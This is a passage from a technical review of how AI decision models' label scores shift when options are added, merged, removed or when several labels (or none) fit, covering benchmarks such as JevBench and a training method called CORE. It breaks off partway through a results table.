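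But picking the label with the highest yes-probability gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than asking a Choice question with the same labels. With 128 labels, accuracy was 69.3% for Noul and 84.9% for Choice. Ties between rounded probabilities do not explain the gap. Even if every tie that included the right label had counted as correct, Noul would have reached 78.5% overall, compared with 85.4% for Choice.

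A likely reason is that several labels can fit the same message, and a yes/no question only tests whether one label fits. A customer who asks where a new card is could be asking about a late delivery or about normal delivery times. Choice can compare these two labels. Kev-4B, which scores options independently, also lost more accuracy than Jev as the list grew. Letting options influence each other's scores may therefore help a model choose within a list, even though it makes scores hard to compare across lists. Rajput and colleagues recommend Choice for picking an answer, and separate yes/no questions for scores that have to be comparable.

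### From nats to decisions

A shift of 0.3 nats, typical for a similar label, moves a score of 0.70 to about 0.63 or 0.76, depending on its direction. A system with a threshold of 0.65 or 0.75 could therefore treat the same message differently after someone adds a label. The 1-nat shift at 255 labels moves 0.70 to between 0.46 and 0.86. These figures assume that the two labels share nearly all the probability.

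The top answer is much more stable than the scores. With two labels, a shift of 0.3 nats can change the winner only if the leading label scores below 0.57. Across all BANKING77 texts, adding a paraphrase changed the top answer in 15% of cases and adding any other label changed it in 5% to 6%, compared with 1% between identical calls. On contested texts, the rates were 31% for a paraphrase and 14% to 16% for other labels. Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right largely cancelled out, so accuracy was between 85.3% and 86.1% with one added label, compared with 85.5% without it.

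An added label is even less likely to change the answer in clear cases. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Can't Jev Decide?*, asked Jev to find a user's access code in a long record. It chose correctly every time from lists of 2 to 64 codes, with a probability close to one. Even a shift of one nat would lower a score of 0.99 only to 0.97.

Rajput and colleagues measured the shifts only on contested texts, so those figures cannot be applied to clear cases. They also tested only one version of Jev, 1.13.0, on tasks with one correct label, and used label names instead of detailed descriptions. TypeSafe has since released version 1.14. A language model drafted the paraphrases. Another check by a language model suggested that about 15 of the "wrong" similar labels used with contested texts may have been plausible answers, which would slightly inflate the shifts for similar labels.

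Rounding could also cause errors, because Jev reports scores in steps of 0.01. A drop in the rival's score from 0.05 to 0.04 moves the log-odds by 0.21 nats, as much as an unrelated label typically does. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on texts where the rival scored at least 0.10 in the two-label test, since one step there changes the log-odds about half as much. The shifts were still 0.21 to 0.30 nats for the four ordinary kinds of label and 0.61 for paraphrases, so rounding is unlikely to explain the result.

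### Predicting what happens when options are removed

If changing the list of labels only rescales the scores, a developer can predict the effect of removing labels without running the model again. Li and Chen (2026), in *JevCascade*, tested this on six families of open decision models, which did not include Jev. They took the scores from the full list, dropped those of the removed labels, renormalised the rest and used the highest-scoring label as the predicted answer. They then ran the model on the shorter list and compared its accuracy with that of the predicted answers.

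Li and Chen report that the predictions were within 4.2 percentage points of the measured accuracy, and exact for one family. This held even when accuracy changed a lot. On CLINC150, cutting the list from 150 labels to five well-chosen ones raised the accuracy of a small model, Kev-0.8B, from 69.0% to 95.4%. Two Qwen models that received the list in their prompts were harder to predict, with errors of 1.6 to 15.8 points.

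When the list was shortened to the labels that the model itself rated most plausible, errors often exceeded the 4.2-point limit, reaching 14.2 points for Kev-0.8B with three labels. The labels on such a shortlist have similar scores, so small shifts can change which one ranks first. Putting the right label first on a shortlist of 15 also lowered Kev-0.8B's accuracy from 62% to 43%. Order would have no effect if the model scored each option entirely on its own. Kev-4B's near-perfect stability in the tests by Rajput and colleagues may therefore not extend to Kev-0.8B or to other kinds of list.

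These results are compatible with the shifts in Jev, because accuracy depends only on which label scores highest. Renormalising never changes the order of the remaining labels, so Li and Chen's method predicts the new top label from the old ranking. That ranking can still be correct even if the renormalised probabilities are wrong. Some wrong predictions about individual texts also cancel out in the total, as the changes in top answers did for Jev.

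Li and Chen conclude that the probabilities are much less reliable than the ranking, because an estimate based on the average probability of the right label missed the measured accuracy by 21 points. Part of that gap could come from using the wrong average, since this average can differ from accuracy even when a model is perfectly calibrated. If such a model gives every text a score of 0.70 for one label and 0.30 for another, it is right 70% of the time, but the average probability it gives to the right label is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58.

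Munot compared renormalised probabilities with measured ones in a test that included Jev. The test used lists with several correct options. Munot removed the highest-scoring correct option and recorded the new score of the next correct one. Renormalising gave a predicted average of 0.77 for choosing software tools, 0.80 for finding relevant passages and 0.72 for identifying violated articles in human rights cases. Jev's actual averages were 0.72, 0.67 and 0.71, so the predictions were too high by 5, 13 and 1 percentage points. Errors for individual lists may have been larger.

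Khan and colleagues found a similar gap between rankings and probabilities in Laya. They tested the right label against each wrong one separately, then combined the results to predict the outcome with the full list of 12 or 24 labels. The predicted accuracy was within 4.7 points of the measured accuracy, but the predicted probability of the right label was off by 9 to 23 points on average.

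## Texts that fit several offered labels, or none

Rajput and colleagues tested Jev only on texts with one correct label. Many real texts fit several labels on a list, or none. A forum message can be both a threat and an insult, and a holiday greeting is neither. Normalised scores handle both cases badly because they always sum to one across the labels.

### What a total of one leaves out

Normalised scores add up to one, so if two labels are certainly correct, they can't both score above 0.5. If five are correct, at least one of them scores 0.2 or less. If none are correct, at least one label on a list of *n* still scores 1/*n* or more.

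The table shows invented per-label scores for three messages, and the normalised scores that result from dividing each by their sum.

| Message | threat, per-label | insult, per-label | threat, normalised | insult, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly both | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unclear | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Clearly neither | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A moderator who sees only the normalised scores can't tell these messages apart. Listing every combination ("threat only", "insult only", "both", "neither") would solve the problem, because exactly one combination is always true. But each added label doubles the number of combinations, and eight labels produce 256, which exceeds Jev's limit of 255 options.

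Softmax often splits the total unevenly, even between two labels that clearly fit. Suppose "threat" has a logit of 6 and "insult" a logit of 3. Separate sigmoids give them 0.998 and 0.95, so both count as correct. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 3, so it gives "threat" 0.95 and "insult" 0.05.

### Two correct answers in three decision models

In October 2026, Munot measured such splits in Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. The tests used 497 requests from the MetaTool dataset that need two software tools, 7,405 questions from HotpotQA that need two passages of text, and 192 human rights cases with violations of two to four articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. Nearly all the lists had ten options, and Munot asked the models for every correct one.

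One question is whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older. One passage gives Rubin's date of birth and another gives Sharapova's, so the answer requires both. Jev gave Rubin's passage 0.93 and Sharapova's 0.07, and the other two models' scores were just as lopsided. When Munot replaced the names, dates and places with invented ones, Jev and d1 still gave the higher score to the older player's passage, but Luna switched to the younger player's.

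Across the three models and datasets, the highest-scoring correct option averaged 55 to 74 percentage points more than the lowest-scoring correct option. This gap isn't necessarily an error, since one tool may be more useful than another. But an option could also score low because another correct option was on the list. Jev gave the second correct tool an average score of 0.11, which rose to 0.71 when Munot removed the first correct tool.

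The models ranked the options better than they scored them. They put every correct option above every wrong one in 52% to 85% of lists. But in 28% to 50% of those lists, at least one correct option scored below 1/*n*, the score each option would get if all *n* were scored equally.

### Five identical copies

To rule out differences in relevance, Munot offered each model five identical copies of one correct option. The models' interfaces reject exact duplicates, so each copy had a random ID as its name. Munot sent each list in five orders, so every copy appeared once in every position. An even split would give each copy 0.20.

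| Model | Gap between different correct options (points) | Gap between identical copies (points) | How often the first copy scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 58–74 | 17–26 | 10–66% |
| Liquid d1 | 55–57 | 37–77 | 97–98% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 55–61 | 51–79 | 76–98% |

The ranges cover the three datasets. Some of Jev's gap is random noise, because the highest of five noisy scores always exceeds the lowest. The run-to-run noise that Rajput and colleagues measured would produce a gap of about 5 points, so most of the 17 to 26 points must have another cause.

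In d1 and Luna, that cause is mainly the copy's position in the list. In one list, Luna gave the first copy 0.82 and the others between 0.02 and 0.09. Jev chose the first copy in 66% of the HotpotQA lists, but the last copy in 56% of the lists about human rights cases.

A program that needs only one option can safely take any of the copies, but a program that treats a score of 0.02 as evidence against an option can wrongly reject a copy because the scores are uneven. Position had much less effect when the options differed and only one was correct. Moving the correct tool from first place to tenth changed the accuracy of Jev and d1 by at most 4 percentage points, although Luna's fell from 80% to 67%.

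### The vendors' advice on thresholds

Vendors encourage developers to automate actions based on these scores. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026), TypeSafe's founder, presents Jev as a source of decisions that software can use directly. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists "confidence-gated routing" among its patterns for developers. Snowflake's *Cortex AI Functions*, which documents another company's decision model, suggests using the scores to determine whether software acts on a result automatically, passes it to a person or falls back on another method. OpenAI's *Decisions* describes a service that checks conditions, selects from fixed options and scores content against a rubric. Munot reports that OpenAI recommends probability thresholds for routing, filtering and review.

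Routing usually depends only on the top label, and a threshold can work well if exactly one label is correct. On lists with one correct option, Munot found an expected calibration error of 1 to 14 percentage points. But if two labels are correct and the model gives one of them a score of 0.93, the message passes the threshold and the program doesn't act on the other label.

TypeSafe's documentation also uses a threshold to select several labels at once. In its example, as Munot describes it, two of the three options are correct, and the program keeps every option that scores at least 0.25. On Munot's ten-option lists, the best thresholds were between 0.02 and 0.08. Jev's scores for the second correct option averaged only 0.11 to 0.19, depending on the dataset, so a threshold of 0.25 would miss many of these options.

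The two figures are not directly comparable because the lists differ in length. An even split among three options gives each 0.33, and 0.25 is three quarters of that. For ten options, the same proportion gives 0.075, which is within the range that worked best. The example may be reasonable for a list of three, but a developer who uses 0.25 with a longer list will lose correct labels. A cutoff of 0.25 also limits the result to four labels, since five scores of 0.25 would exceed the total of one.

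Even the best threshold often failed to return exactly the right set of options. The table shows how often it succeeded, both for scores from the list and for separate yes/no questions about each option. Munot chose each threshold on the same examples used to test it, so these success rates are somewhat inflated.

| Dataset and model | All correct options ranked above all wrong ones | Exact set from list scores (best threshold) | Exact set from yes/no scores (best threshold) |
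|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: Jev | 73% | 57% (0.02) | 31% (0.35) |
| Tools: Liquid d1 | 70% | 46% (0.06) | 38% (0.60) |
| Tools: Luna | 52% | 34% (0.05) | 24% (0.10) |
| Passages: Jev | 83% | 62% (0.03) | 29% (0.13) |
| Passages: Liquid d1 | 85% | 64% (0.02) | 27% (0.06) |
| Passages: Luna | 71% | 49% (0.08) | 27% (0.05) |
| Human rights: Jev | 79% | 52% (0.04) | 44% (0.53) |
| Human rights: Liquid d1 | 76% | 48% (0.02) | 54% (0.63) |
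| Human rights: Luna | 72% | 54% (0.04) | 38% (0.31) |

A single threshold can fail even if the correct options rank above the wrong ones on every list. Suppose the two correct options on one list score 0.93 and 0.07. On another list, the two correct options score 0.60 and 0.25, and a wrong option scores 0.10. A threshold low enough to accept the correct option at 0.07 also accepts the wrong option at 0.10.

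If the number of correct options is known, a program can do better by taking that many from the top of the ranking, whatever their scores. Every HotpotQA question has two correct passages, so taking Jev's top two would have returned the exact set for 83% of questions, compared with 62% for the best threshold. In practice, the number is rarely known in advance, since a forum, for example, can't assume that every message breaks exactly two rules.

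### Asking about each option separately

Asking a separate yes/no question about each option removes the limit on the total, so two correct options can both score close to one. But in Munot's tests, separate questions recovered the exact set less often than the list did in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was d1 on the human rights cases, where separate questions recovered the exact set 54% of the time and the list 48%. With only 192 cases, the 95% intervals for these two figures overlap widely, so the difference could be due to chance.

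The thresholds explain only part of the loss, because the rankings were also worse or no better. With yes/no questions, the models ranked every correct option above every wrong one in 42% to 76% of examples. Rajput and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy when they replaced Jev's Choice question with separate Noul questions. Comparing options side by side seems to help even when several are correct.

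The best yes/no threshold ranged from 0.05 to 0.63, so developers can't assume 0.5 is best. At 0.5, the models returned the exact set of labels for only 7% to 49% of examples. The yes/no scores between 0.1 and 1 were also poorly calibrated, with errors of 8 to 18 percentage points.

The wording of the questions may have contributed to the poor results on HotpotQA. Munot asked whether each passage "supports the answer", but neither tennis player's date of birth alone shows who is older. Jev gave Sharapova's passage only 0.14. When Munot asked instead whether the passage had information that answers part of the question, Jev's score for it rose to 0.52, while the highest score among the eight irrelevant passages rose only from 0.05 to 0.10. The new wording worked less well for Luna. Its score for Sharapova's passage rose from 0.00 to 0.96, but its highest score for an irrelevant passage also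 rose, from 0.01 to 0.50. Munot tried these wordings on only this question.

### Writing the labels one after another

A language model can write several labels in a row. In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters do this. The tasks included naming every emotion in a tweet and naming the moral values in a comment. Each prompt contained ten worked examples. Whenever a model was about to write a label, the researchers computed a softmax over the first tokens of all the labels.

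At each step, the larger models and those with additional training usually gave one label a probability near one and the rest near zero, including labels they wrote immediately afterwards. For a tweet that expresses joy and surprise, such a model might give "joy" 0.97 and "surprise" 0.02, then give "surprise" 0.96 after writing "joy".

Each of these probabilities is the chance that a label comes next, not the chance that it applies to the text. If a model will always write "joy" and then "surprise", the probability of "surprise" at the first step should be near zero. A program that reads only the first step would miss labels that the model will include.

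The order of the remaining labels was not a reliable guide either. In 48% to 69% of cases in the tweets, depending on the model, the model wrote a different label next from the one with the second-highest probability at the first step. In those cases, it usually never wrote the second-ranked label at all. The probabilities also hardly differed between steps where the model was about to stop and steps where it would continue.

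Models gave a text several labels more often when more of the worked examples in the prompt had several. A developer who includes only single-label examples may therefore get only one label for texts that fit two.

Ma and colleagues tried several ways to get more useful scores without further training. In the first, they took each label's highest probability from any step of the model's finished output. In the second, they asked the model separately whether each label was "reasonable". In the third, the model chose between labels two at a time, and they combined the results into scores. The table gives the average F1 per text for the 70-billion-parameter model and for a small BERT classifier that the researchers trained for each task. The emotion data in the table are from GoEmotions, a different dataset from the tweets.

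| Method | Emotions | Moral values |
|---|---|---|
| Labels the model wrote | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Highest probability from any step | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Separate question for each label | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Choice between each pair of labels | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| BERT trained on the task | 0.64 | 0.82 |

None of these methods beat the others on both tasks, and all did much worse than the trained classifier. The study covers only Llama models, so newer models from other developers may behave differently.

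*Koa-decision* (2026) proposes training a language model to spread its probability over all the correct labels in one step, then selecting every label that scores high enough. The paper does not specify the target distribution or the threshold. If the target were an even split and the training worked perfectly, two correct labels would get 0.5 each, five would get 0.2 each, and wrong labels would get 0. A low threshold would then recover the right set. An even split would not solve the problem of texts that fit no label, because the probabilities would still have to sum to one.

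### Lists with no correct option

Munot also tested lists with no correct option. Jev and d1 answered all of them. The average top score ranged from 0.49 to 0.87 across the three models and the datasets. In human rights cases with no violation, Jev's top score averaged 0.83, so a rule that sends scores below 0.8 to a person would miss many of these cases.

A refusal from Luna could be a useful sign that no option fits, but not a reliable one. Luna refused 46% of the lists of random options, but also about 5% of the lists of identical copies of the correct option, and its refusals included no reasons.

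An obvious remedy is to add the option "none of the above". The table shows how often the models chose it when it was the only correct answer.

| Other options on the list | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tools | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Random passages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong passages from the original HotpotQA list | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| Articles in human rights cases without a violation | 37% | 7% | 17% |

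The "none of the above" option worked well when the other labels were plainly irrelevant, and worst in the human rights cases. This is probably because the facts of a case describe a grievance, which can match an article closely even if the court finds no violation. In moderation, the option could likewise be least reliable where it is most needed, on messages that resemble violations but aren't, such as a joke among friends or a news report about a threat.

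### Choosing the least wrong answer

Earlier studies of general language models found the same weakness. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, gave 28 models exam questions and replaced the correct answer with "None of the above". Accuracy typically fell by 30% to 50%, even though the models reasoned before answering. DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. When "None of the above" replaced a wrong answer instead, accuracy was about the same as on the original questions.

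Some of the answers counted as wrong may have been defensible. If the correct answer to a question about an unborn animal is "a fetus", then "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice once "a fetus" is removed. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter out such questions, but it agreed with a person on only 72.4% of a sample of 200. Scores fell least in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer first and then see that it is not on the list.

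Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, ruled out ignorance as the main explanation. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly regardless of the order of the options. They then replaced the correct answer with "None of the above". GPT-4o chose the new option about 60% of the time, and Llama 3 70B less than 25%. Two worked examples in the prompt raised these rates to about 68% and 30%.

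Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model may pick the option with the fewest faults without judging any option to be right. To check this, they turned each option into a true-or-false question. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o accepted 95% of the correct options but rejected only 73% of the wrong ones, and Llama 3 70B rejected only 42% of them. Separate yes/no questions therefore don't guarantee that a model will recognise when nothing fits.

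These models are old by now. The decision models' results suggest that the easiest cases, those with random options, are no longer a problem, but that close wrong answers still cause errors, as in the human rights cases.

The wording of the extra option also matters. In tests by Tam and colleagues, Llama 3 8B was right 32% of the time when the correct option read "None of the above", but only 13% when it read "Answer not found". They also trained the model on questions that included "None of the above". With the better of two training methods, its accuracy rose from 29% to 58% when that option was correct, but fell from 64% to 55% when another option was correct. The training apparently made the model more likely to choose the phrase in general, as well as better at telling when it applied. Developers therefore need to test a "none" option both on texts that fit a label and on texts that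 don't.

### The cost of adding "other"

An "other" or "none" option takes part of the total score even when another label is correct. In the forum example from the first section, "threat" scored 0.66, "insult" 0.24 and "neutral" 0.10. If the forum adds "other" with a logit of 1.0, the new label gets 0.20 and "threat" falls to 0.53. With a threshold of 0.6, the forum would hide the message before the change but not after it.

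Munot, like Tam and colleagues, recorded how often models chose such an option or answered correctly. Neither measured how much probability the option takes from a correct label.

In principle, the forum could also compare each label's score with the score for "other". In the example, the ratio of "threat" to "other" is 2.7, and it stays the same whatever else is on the list, as long as the logits don't change. Dividing the score for "threat" by the combined score of "threat" and "other" gives 0.73. If the forum does this for each label, several labels, or none, can score above 0.5.

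Ma and colleagues tested this method with "none" as the comparison, using the probabilities from the first label a model wrote. The method performed poorly. For Llama 3 70B, the scores for seven emotions differed by an average of 0.67 from the share of human annotators who chose each emotion. Giving a score of one to the labels the model wrote and zero to all others reduced the average error to 0.19.

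A likely reason is that the logit for "none" drops when any offered label fits the text. If a comment clearly expresses joy, that logit may fall below the one for "fear", which then scores above 0.5 even though the comment expresses no fear.

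## Labels merged, split and removed: tests of consistency and a training method

Besides adding "other" to a label list, the people who maintain it merge labels that moderators keep confusing, split labels that have become too broad, and drop labels nobody uses. If the labels are mutually exclusive and the scores are meant as probabilities, probability theory determines how the scores should change after each of these edits. We can therefore test a classifier without knowing the right answers, by checking whether its scores change that way.

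### Rules for regrouped labels

In the forum example, "threat" scores 0.66, "insult" 0.24 and "neutral" 0.10. The table shows what coherent scores would be after five changes to the list of labels.

| Change | Coherent scores |
|---|---|
| Merge "threat" and "insult" into "threat or insult" | 0.90 for the merged label, 0.10 for "neutral" |
| Split "threat" into "threat of violence" and "other threat" | 0.66 for the two parts together, the rest unchanged |
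| Add an exact copy of "threat" | 0.33 for each copy, the rest unchanged |
| Remove "insult" | 0.87 for "threat", 0.13 for "neutral" |
| Add "recipe" | The ratios among the three old labels stay the same |

The last two rules match Luce's axiom and hold only if the added or removed label doesn't overlap with the others. A copy overlaps with the original label, so the rule for copies matches Tversky's elimination by aspects.

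A classifier with fixed logits automatically satisfies the last two rules, but not the others. A merged label, for example, is new text with its own logit. If "threat" has a logit of 2.0 and "insult" has 1.0, the coherent logit for "threat or insult" is ln(*e*² + *e*¹), or 2.31, but nothing in the classifier ensures that value. If the merged label's logit were instead 1.5, the average of the two, it would score 0.80 instead of 0.90.

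People break the merging rule too. They tend to give an event a lower probability than the total they give its parts when judging each part separately, a pattern called subadditivity. For example, someone might put the chance of a delayed journey at 30%, but give 15% each to traffic and bad weather and 10% to a breakdown, which adds up to 40%. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, in which people can give the same event different probabilities when it is described differently. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (Noh, Hong and Kang, 2026) found the same pattern of subadditivity in models that answer questions about images.

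### Fifty rules and 21 models

*JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tests 21 openly released decision models, not including Jev, against 50 rules of this kind. Each rule has 24 tests. In a typical test, the model answers a question about a text, then a changed version of that question about the same text. The texts are 240 synthetic documents from 12 fields, including customer support, content moderation and finance.

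Feng measures a violation as half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's scores and the scores the rule requires. A model passes a test if the result is at most 0.05. In the forum example, removing "insult" should give scores of 0.87 and 0.13. A model that returned 0.84 and 0.16 would be off by 0.03 and pass, while one that returned 0.80 and 0.20 would be off by 0.07 and fail.

This tolerance is much more lenient for clear cases than for close ones. A shift of 0.2 nats reaches the limit if two labels score 0.50 each, but it takes 1.8 nats if one of them scores 0.99. A model can therefore pass many tests just because it is very confident.

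Three of the rules concern changes to the list of options. Feng added an off-topic option, removed one option, or offered only two options from a longer list, and checked whether the ratios among the shared options stayed the same. On average, the models passed 87% of the tests with an added option, 72% with a removed option and 67% with only two options. Open-Jev-9B, Von and CLM passed all 72 tests. Verdict, which Feng had to run on third-party software, passed 24.

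### How the models read their options

The table groups the models by how they turn options into scores. Decoders are language models that generate text, while encoders only process it.

| Method | Models | Share of option-list tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate vectors for the text and each option (CLM) | 1 | 100% |
| Decoder with a pointer head, which scores the options themselves | 4 | 85–90% |
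| Decoder, probabilities of answer letters | 7 | 64–81% |
| Decoder with another trained scoring layer | 3 | 72–100% |
| Encoder with one marker per option | 4 | 33–100% |
| Two encoders trained to imitate a larger model | 2 | 50% and 69% |

CLM's perfect result follows from its design, in which no option can affect another option's logit. *UltraBERT-JEV* (2026) explains that CLM turns the text and each option into separate vectors and scores each option by its cosine similarity to the text, much as CLIP does with images and captions.

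The results for encoders with markers are harder to explain. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* describes a method in which the program inserts a marker for each option into the input and the model computes one number at each marker. The options share an input, so they can influence each other's scores. Laya, which works this way, passed 46% of the option-list tests, and a version trained further on four specific workflows passed 76%. This fits the shifts that Khan and colleagues measured in Laya as its lists grew. But Von, which also uses one marker per option and started from the same encoder, passed every test.

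Running a model once for each option would keep the options from influencing each other but would also make it slow, so the running times may suggest which models do this. Von took 1.19 seconds per request and Laya 0.06, although the two are about the same size. Open-Jev-9B took 4.1 seconds, while Jebadiah 9B, a decoder of similar size, took 0.4. Feng doesn't say whether Von or Open-Jev-9B runs once per option, and slowness alone is weak evidence, because Bespoke-Nimble-9B was also slow, at 2.6 seconds, but passed only 64% of the tests.

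Among decoders, all four models with a pointer head did better than all seven that read answer letters. In one pair with the same training data and underlying language model, the version with a pointer head passed 85% of the tests and the version with letters passed 76%. This may be partly because removing an option can change the letters of the options after it, but Feng did not test this.

One question's options can also affect the scores for another question. Nineteen of the 21 models gave practically the same answer whatever other questions were in the request, as Jev did in the tests by Rajput and colleagues. One of the two exceptions was Bespoke-Nimble-9B, whose prompt for each question includes every other question in the request, with all their options. Reordering the questions changed its scores by more than 0.05 in 23 of 24 tests, and in the worst case by more than 0.9.

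Some developers deliberately let options influence each other. *Jeva* (2026) describes a decision model that processes each option separately but then adjusts its representation of the text to the full set of options. Adding an option can then reverse the order of two others, which cannot happen when each option is scored independently.

A classifier can give up that flexibility without losing much accuracy. Open-Jev-9B answered 88.4% of Feng's questions correctly, close to the best result of 89.2%, although CLM scored only 63.5% and Von 72.2%. However, well over half of these questions were yes/no, and the rest had only four or five possible answers. In the tests by Rajput and colleagues, independent scoring lost the most accuracy on long lists.

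### Two results for Kev-4B

Kev-4B nearly followed Luce's rule in the tests by Rajput and colleagues, but it failed nine of the 72 option-list tests in JevBench, a pass rate of 87.5%. Feng's tolerance of five percentage points doesn't explain the failures, because the typical shifts that Rajput and colleagues measured, at most 0.03 nats, move a probability by less than one percentage point.

The tests differ in other ways. Rajput and colleagues added a label to a list of two short names and averaged the results over both orders of the names. Feng compared single answers, mostly used lists of four options with descriptions, and also removed options or offered them in pairs. Averaging cancels some effects of order, so a model that is sensitive to order could look more stable in Rajput and colleagues' test than in Feng's. Li and Chen found that order mattered for the smaller Kev-0.8B. But neither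 Feng nor Rajput and colleagues explain the nine failures, and nobody has run both tests on the same texts.

### A dummy model with the highest score

Feng combines the results for all 50 rules into a coherence score from 0 to 100. The 21 models scored between 56.5 and 83.9. A dummy model that ignores the text and gives every option the same probability scored higher, at 89.4, although its accuracy was 39.8%, the same as guessing.

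The dummy model does so well because many rules only require that something stay the same. If it gives four options 0.25 each and someone removes one, the other three get 0.33 each and their ratios don't change. It passes every test in four of Feng's five groups of rules: those about rewording, other questions in the request, logical order and changes to the option list. It fails only when a score has to change by a specific amount. If someone merges two of the four options, the new option should get 0.50, but the dummy model gives each of the three options 0.33. It passes eight of the 17 rules in this fifth group (47.1%), and its average over the five groups is 89.4%.

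Flattening any model's scores would therefore raise its coherence without making it more useful. Evaluations also have to measure accuracy alongside stability, because a model can pass all the option-list tests even if its scores don't depend on the text.

The real models did worst in the same fifth group. On average, they passed 59% of the tests that merged two options, 58% of those that split one, and 67% of those that added an exact copy or a paraphrase. When Feng replaced an option with "none of the other options", the new option should have received the old one's score, but it did so in only 46% of tests. Some of those failures may not be errors, because "none of the other options" also covers answers that were never on the list.

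### Yes/no scores and shares of a list

Another rule is that if a list contains the right answer, each option's share should match its score on a yes/no question. If "threat" has a share of 0.66, then the question "Is it a threat?" should also return 0.66. Feng asked models such a question about each option on a list, and a model passed the test only if every answer was within 0.05 of the option's share. The models passed 8% of these tests on average, and the best one passed 29%.

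One possible defence is that the yes/no question doesn't assume that the right answer is on the list. In that case, the yes-probabilities should be in the same proportions as the shares and add up to one or less. Feng checked this for the 464 failures across all the models. In 92% of them, the yes-probabilities violated at least one of these conditions by more than the tolerance allows.

A threshold chosen for one kind of score therefore can't be reused for the other. The yes/no scores often contradict each other, so the mismatch doesn't show that the list scores are at fault. When Feng asked a question and then asked whether it was false that the answer was yes, the two probabilities should have added up to one, but they did so in 7% of tests. In 87% of the failures, both probabilities were on the same side of one half, so the model in effect gave the same answer to a question and its opposite.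 More natural wordings of the opposite question raised the pass rate to 42%.

### "A or B" scored below A

Noh and colleagues studied merged options in more detail using the d3 family, five open decision models with 0.85 to 26 billion parameters that answer multiple-choice questions about images. The 1,050 test questions came from seven benchmarks and had three to six options each. For each question, the researchers merged randomly chosen options into one, such as "upper left or bottom right", without looking at the correct answer.

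One question asks where a guitar is relative to a dog. The smallest model, d3-lite, gave the correct answer, "upper left", a probability of 0.98. When the researchers merged that option with "bottom right", the model gave the merged option a probability of 0.31 and chose "center" instead. The merged option covers everything that "upper left" covers, so its probability should have been at least 0.98.

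This was an extreme case, but the pattern was common. Across 3,427 merged options, d3-lite gave the merged option an average of 11.5 percentage points less than its parts had received in total. In 31% of cases, it gave the merged option at least five points less than the most probable part alone. The results were similar for questions the model had answered correctly, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the shortfall. Larger models also had the problem, with an average shortfall of 5.4 points for the 26-billion-parameter model.

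The models seem to score a merged option by something like the average of its parts. Suppose a model gives "upper left" 0.60, "center" 0.30 and "bottom right" 0.10, and the first and last are then merged. The merged option should score 0.70, the total of the two. Relative to "center", its parts have strengths of 2.0 and 0.33. Their sum is 2.33, which gives the correct score of 0.70. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.82, which gives only 0.45. Noh and colleagues tried four ways of predicting a merged option's strength in four of the models. The sum was the worst predictor in all four models, and the geometric mean was the best in three.

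Ordinary fine-tuning made the problem slightly worse. Training d3-lite on questions with known answers raised its accuracy from 60.8% to 66.6%, but the average shortfall also grew, from 11.5 to 12.3 points. This training makes the model more confident about each question separately, but does not connect the score of "A or B" with the scores of A and B.

### How CORE sets its targets

Their remedy is a training method called CORE, short for "coherence under regrouping". For each training question, it first sets a target probability for every original option. The target combines the untrained model's answer (weight 0.7) with the correct answer (weight 0.3), after 5% of the correct answer's probability has been spread evenly over all the options.

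In the three-option example above, "upper left" is correct. The softened answer gives it 0.967 and each of the others 0.017. The target for "upper left" is therefore 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.967, or 0.71. The same calculation gives "center" 0.215 and "bottom right" 0.075. CORE then derives a target for every changed version of the question.

| Version of the question | upper left | center | bottom right | Other option |
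|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.710 | 0.215 | 0.075 | – |
| "upper left" and "bottom right" merged | – | 0.215 | – | 0.785 (merged) |
| "television" added from another question | 0.705 | 0.215 | 0.075 | 0.006 |
| "center" dropped | 0.895 | – | 0.105 | – |
| "upper left" dropped | – | 0.675 | 0.325 | – |

The merged option's target is 0.785, the sum of 0.710 and 0.075, as coherence requires. A model that reaches all the targets for merged options is therefore coherent on the training questions.

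When options are dropped, CORE's targets don't exactly keep the ratios between the remaining options. If the correct option, "upper left", is dropped, the original targets imply 0.74 for "center", but CORE's formula gives 0.675. The softened answer then treats the remaining options as equally likely, which pulls their targets closer together. CORE therefore trains the model to break the removal rule slightly when the correct option is missing.

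During training, the model assigns probabilities to the options in a version of the question, and the program draws 16 options at random according to those probabilities. The reward for each draw is the logarithm of the ratio of the option's target to the model's probability. If the model gives the merged option 0.45, the reward for drawing that option is ln(0.785/0.45), or 0.56, and the reward for drawing "center" is ln(0.215/0.55), or −0.94. Training therefore raises the probability of the merged option and lowers that of "center". The average reward is highest when the model's probabilities match the targets. Noh and colleagues also trained the model directly on the same targets, without drawing samples, and got nearly the same results, so the benefit comes from the targets, not the reward.

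### Results for merged, added and dropped options

The table compares CORE with other methods on d3-lite. The first three columns of figures show violations, measured as Feng does but in percentage points. "Merged" also includes versions in which the researchers sorted all the options into a few groups. The first accuracy column covers all versions of the questions, and the second covers only the original ones.

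| Method | Merged | Added | Dropped | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained d3-lite | 14.8 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 60.8% | 59.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 14.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 60.8% | 59.6% |
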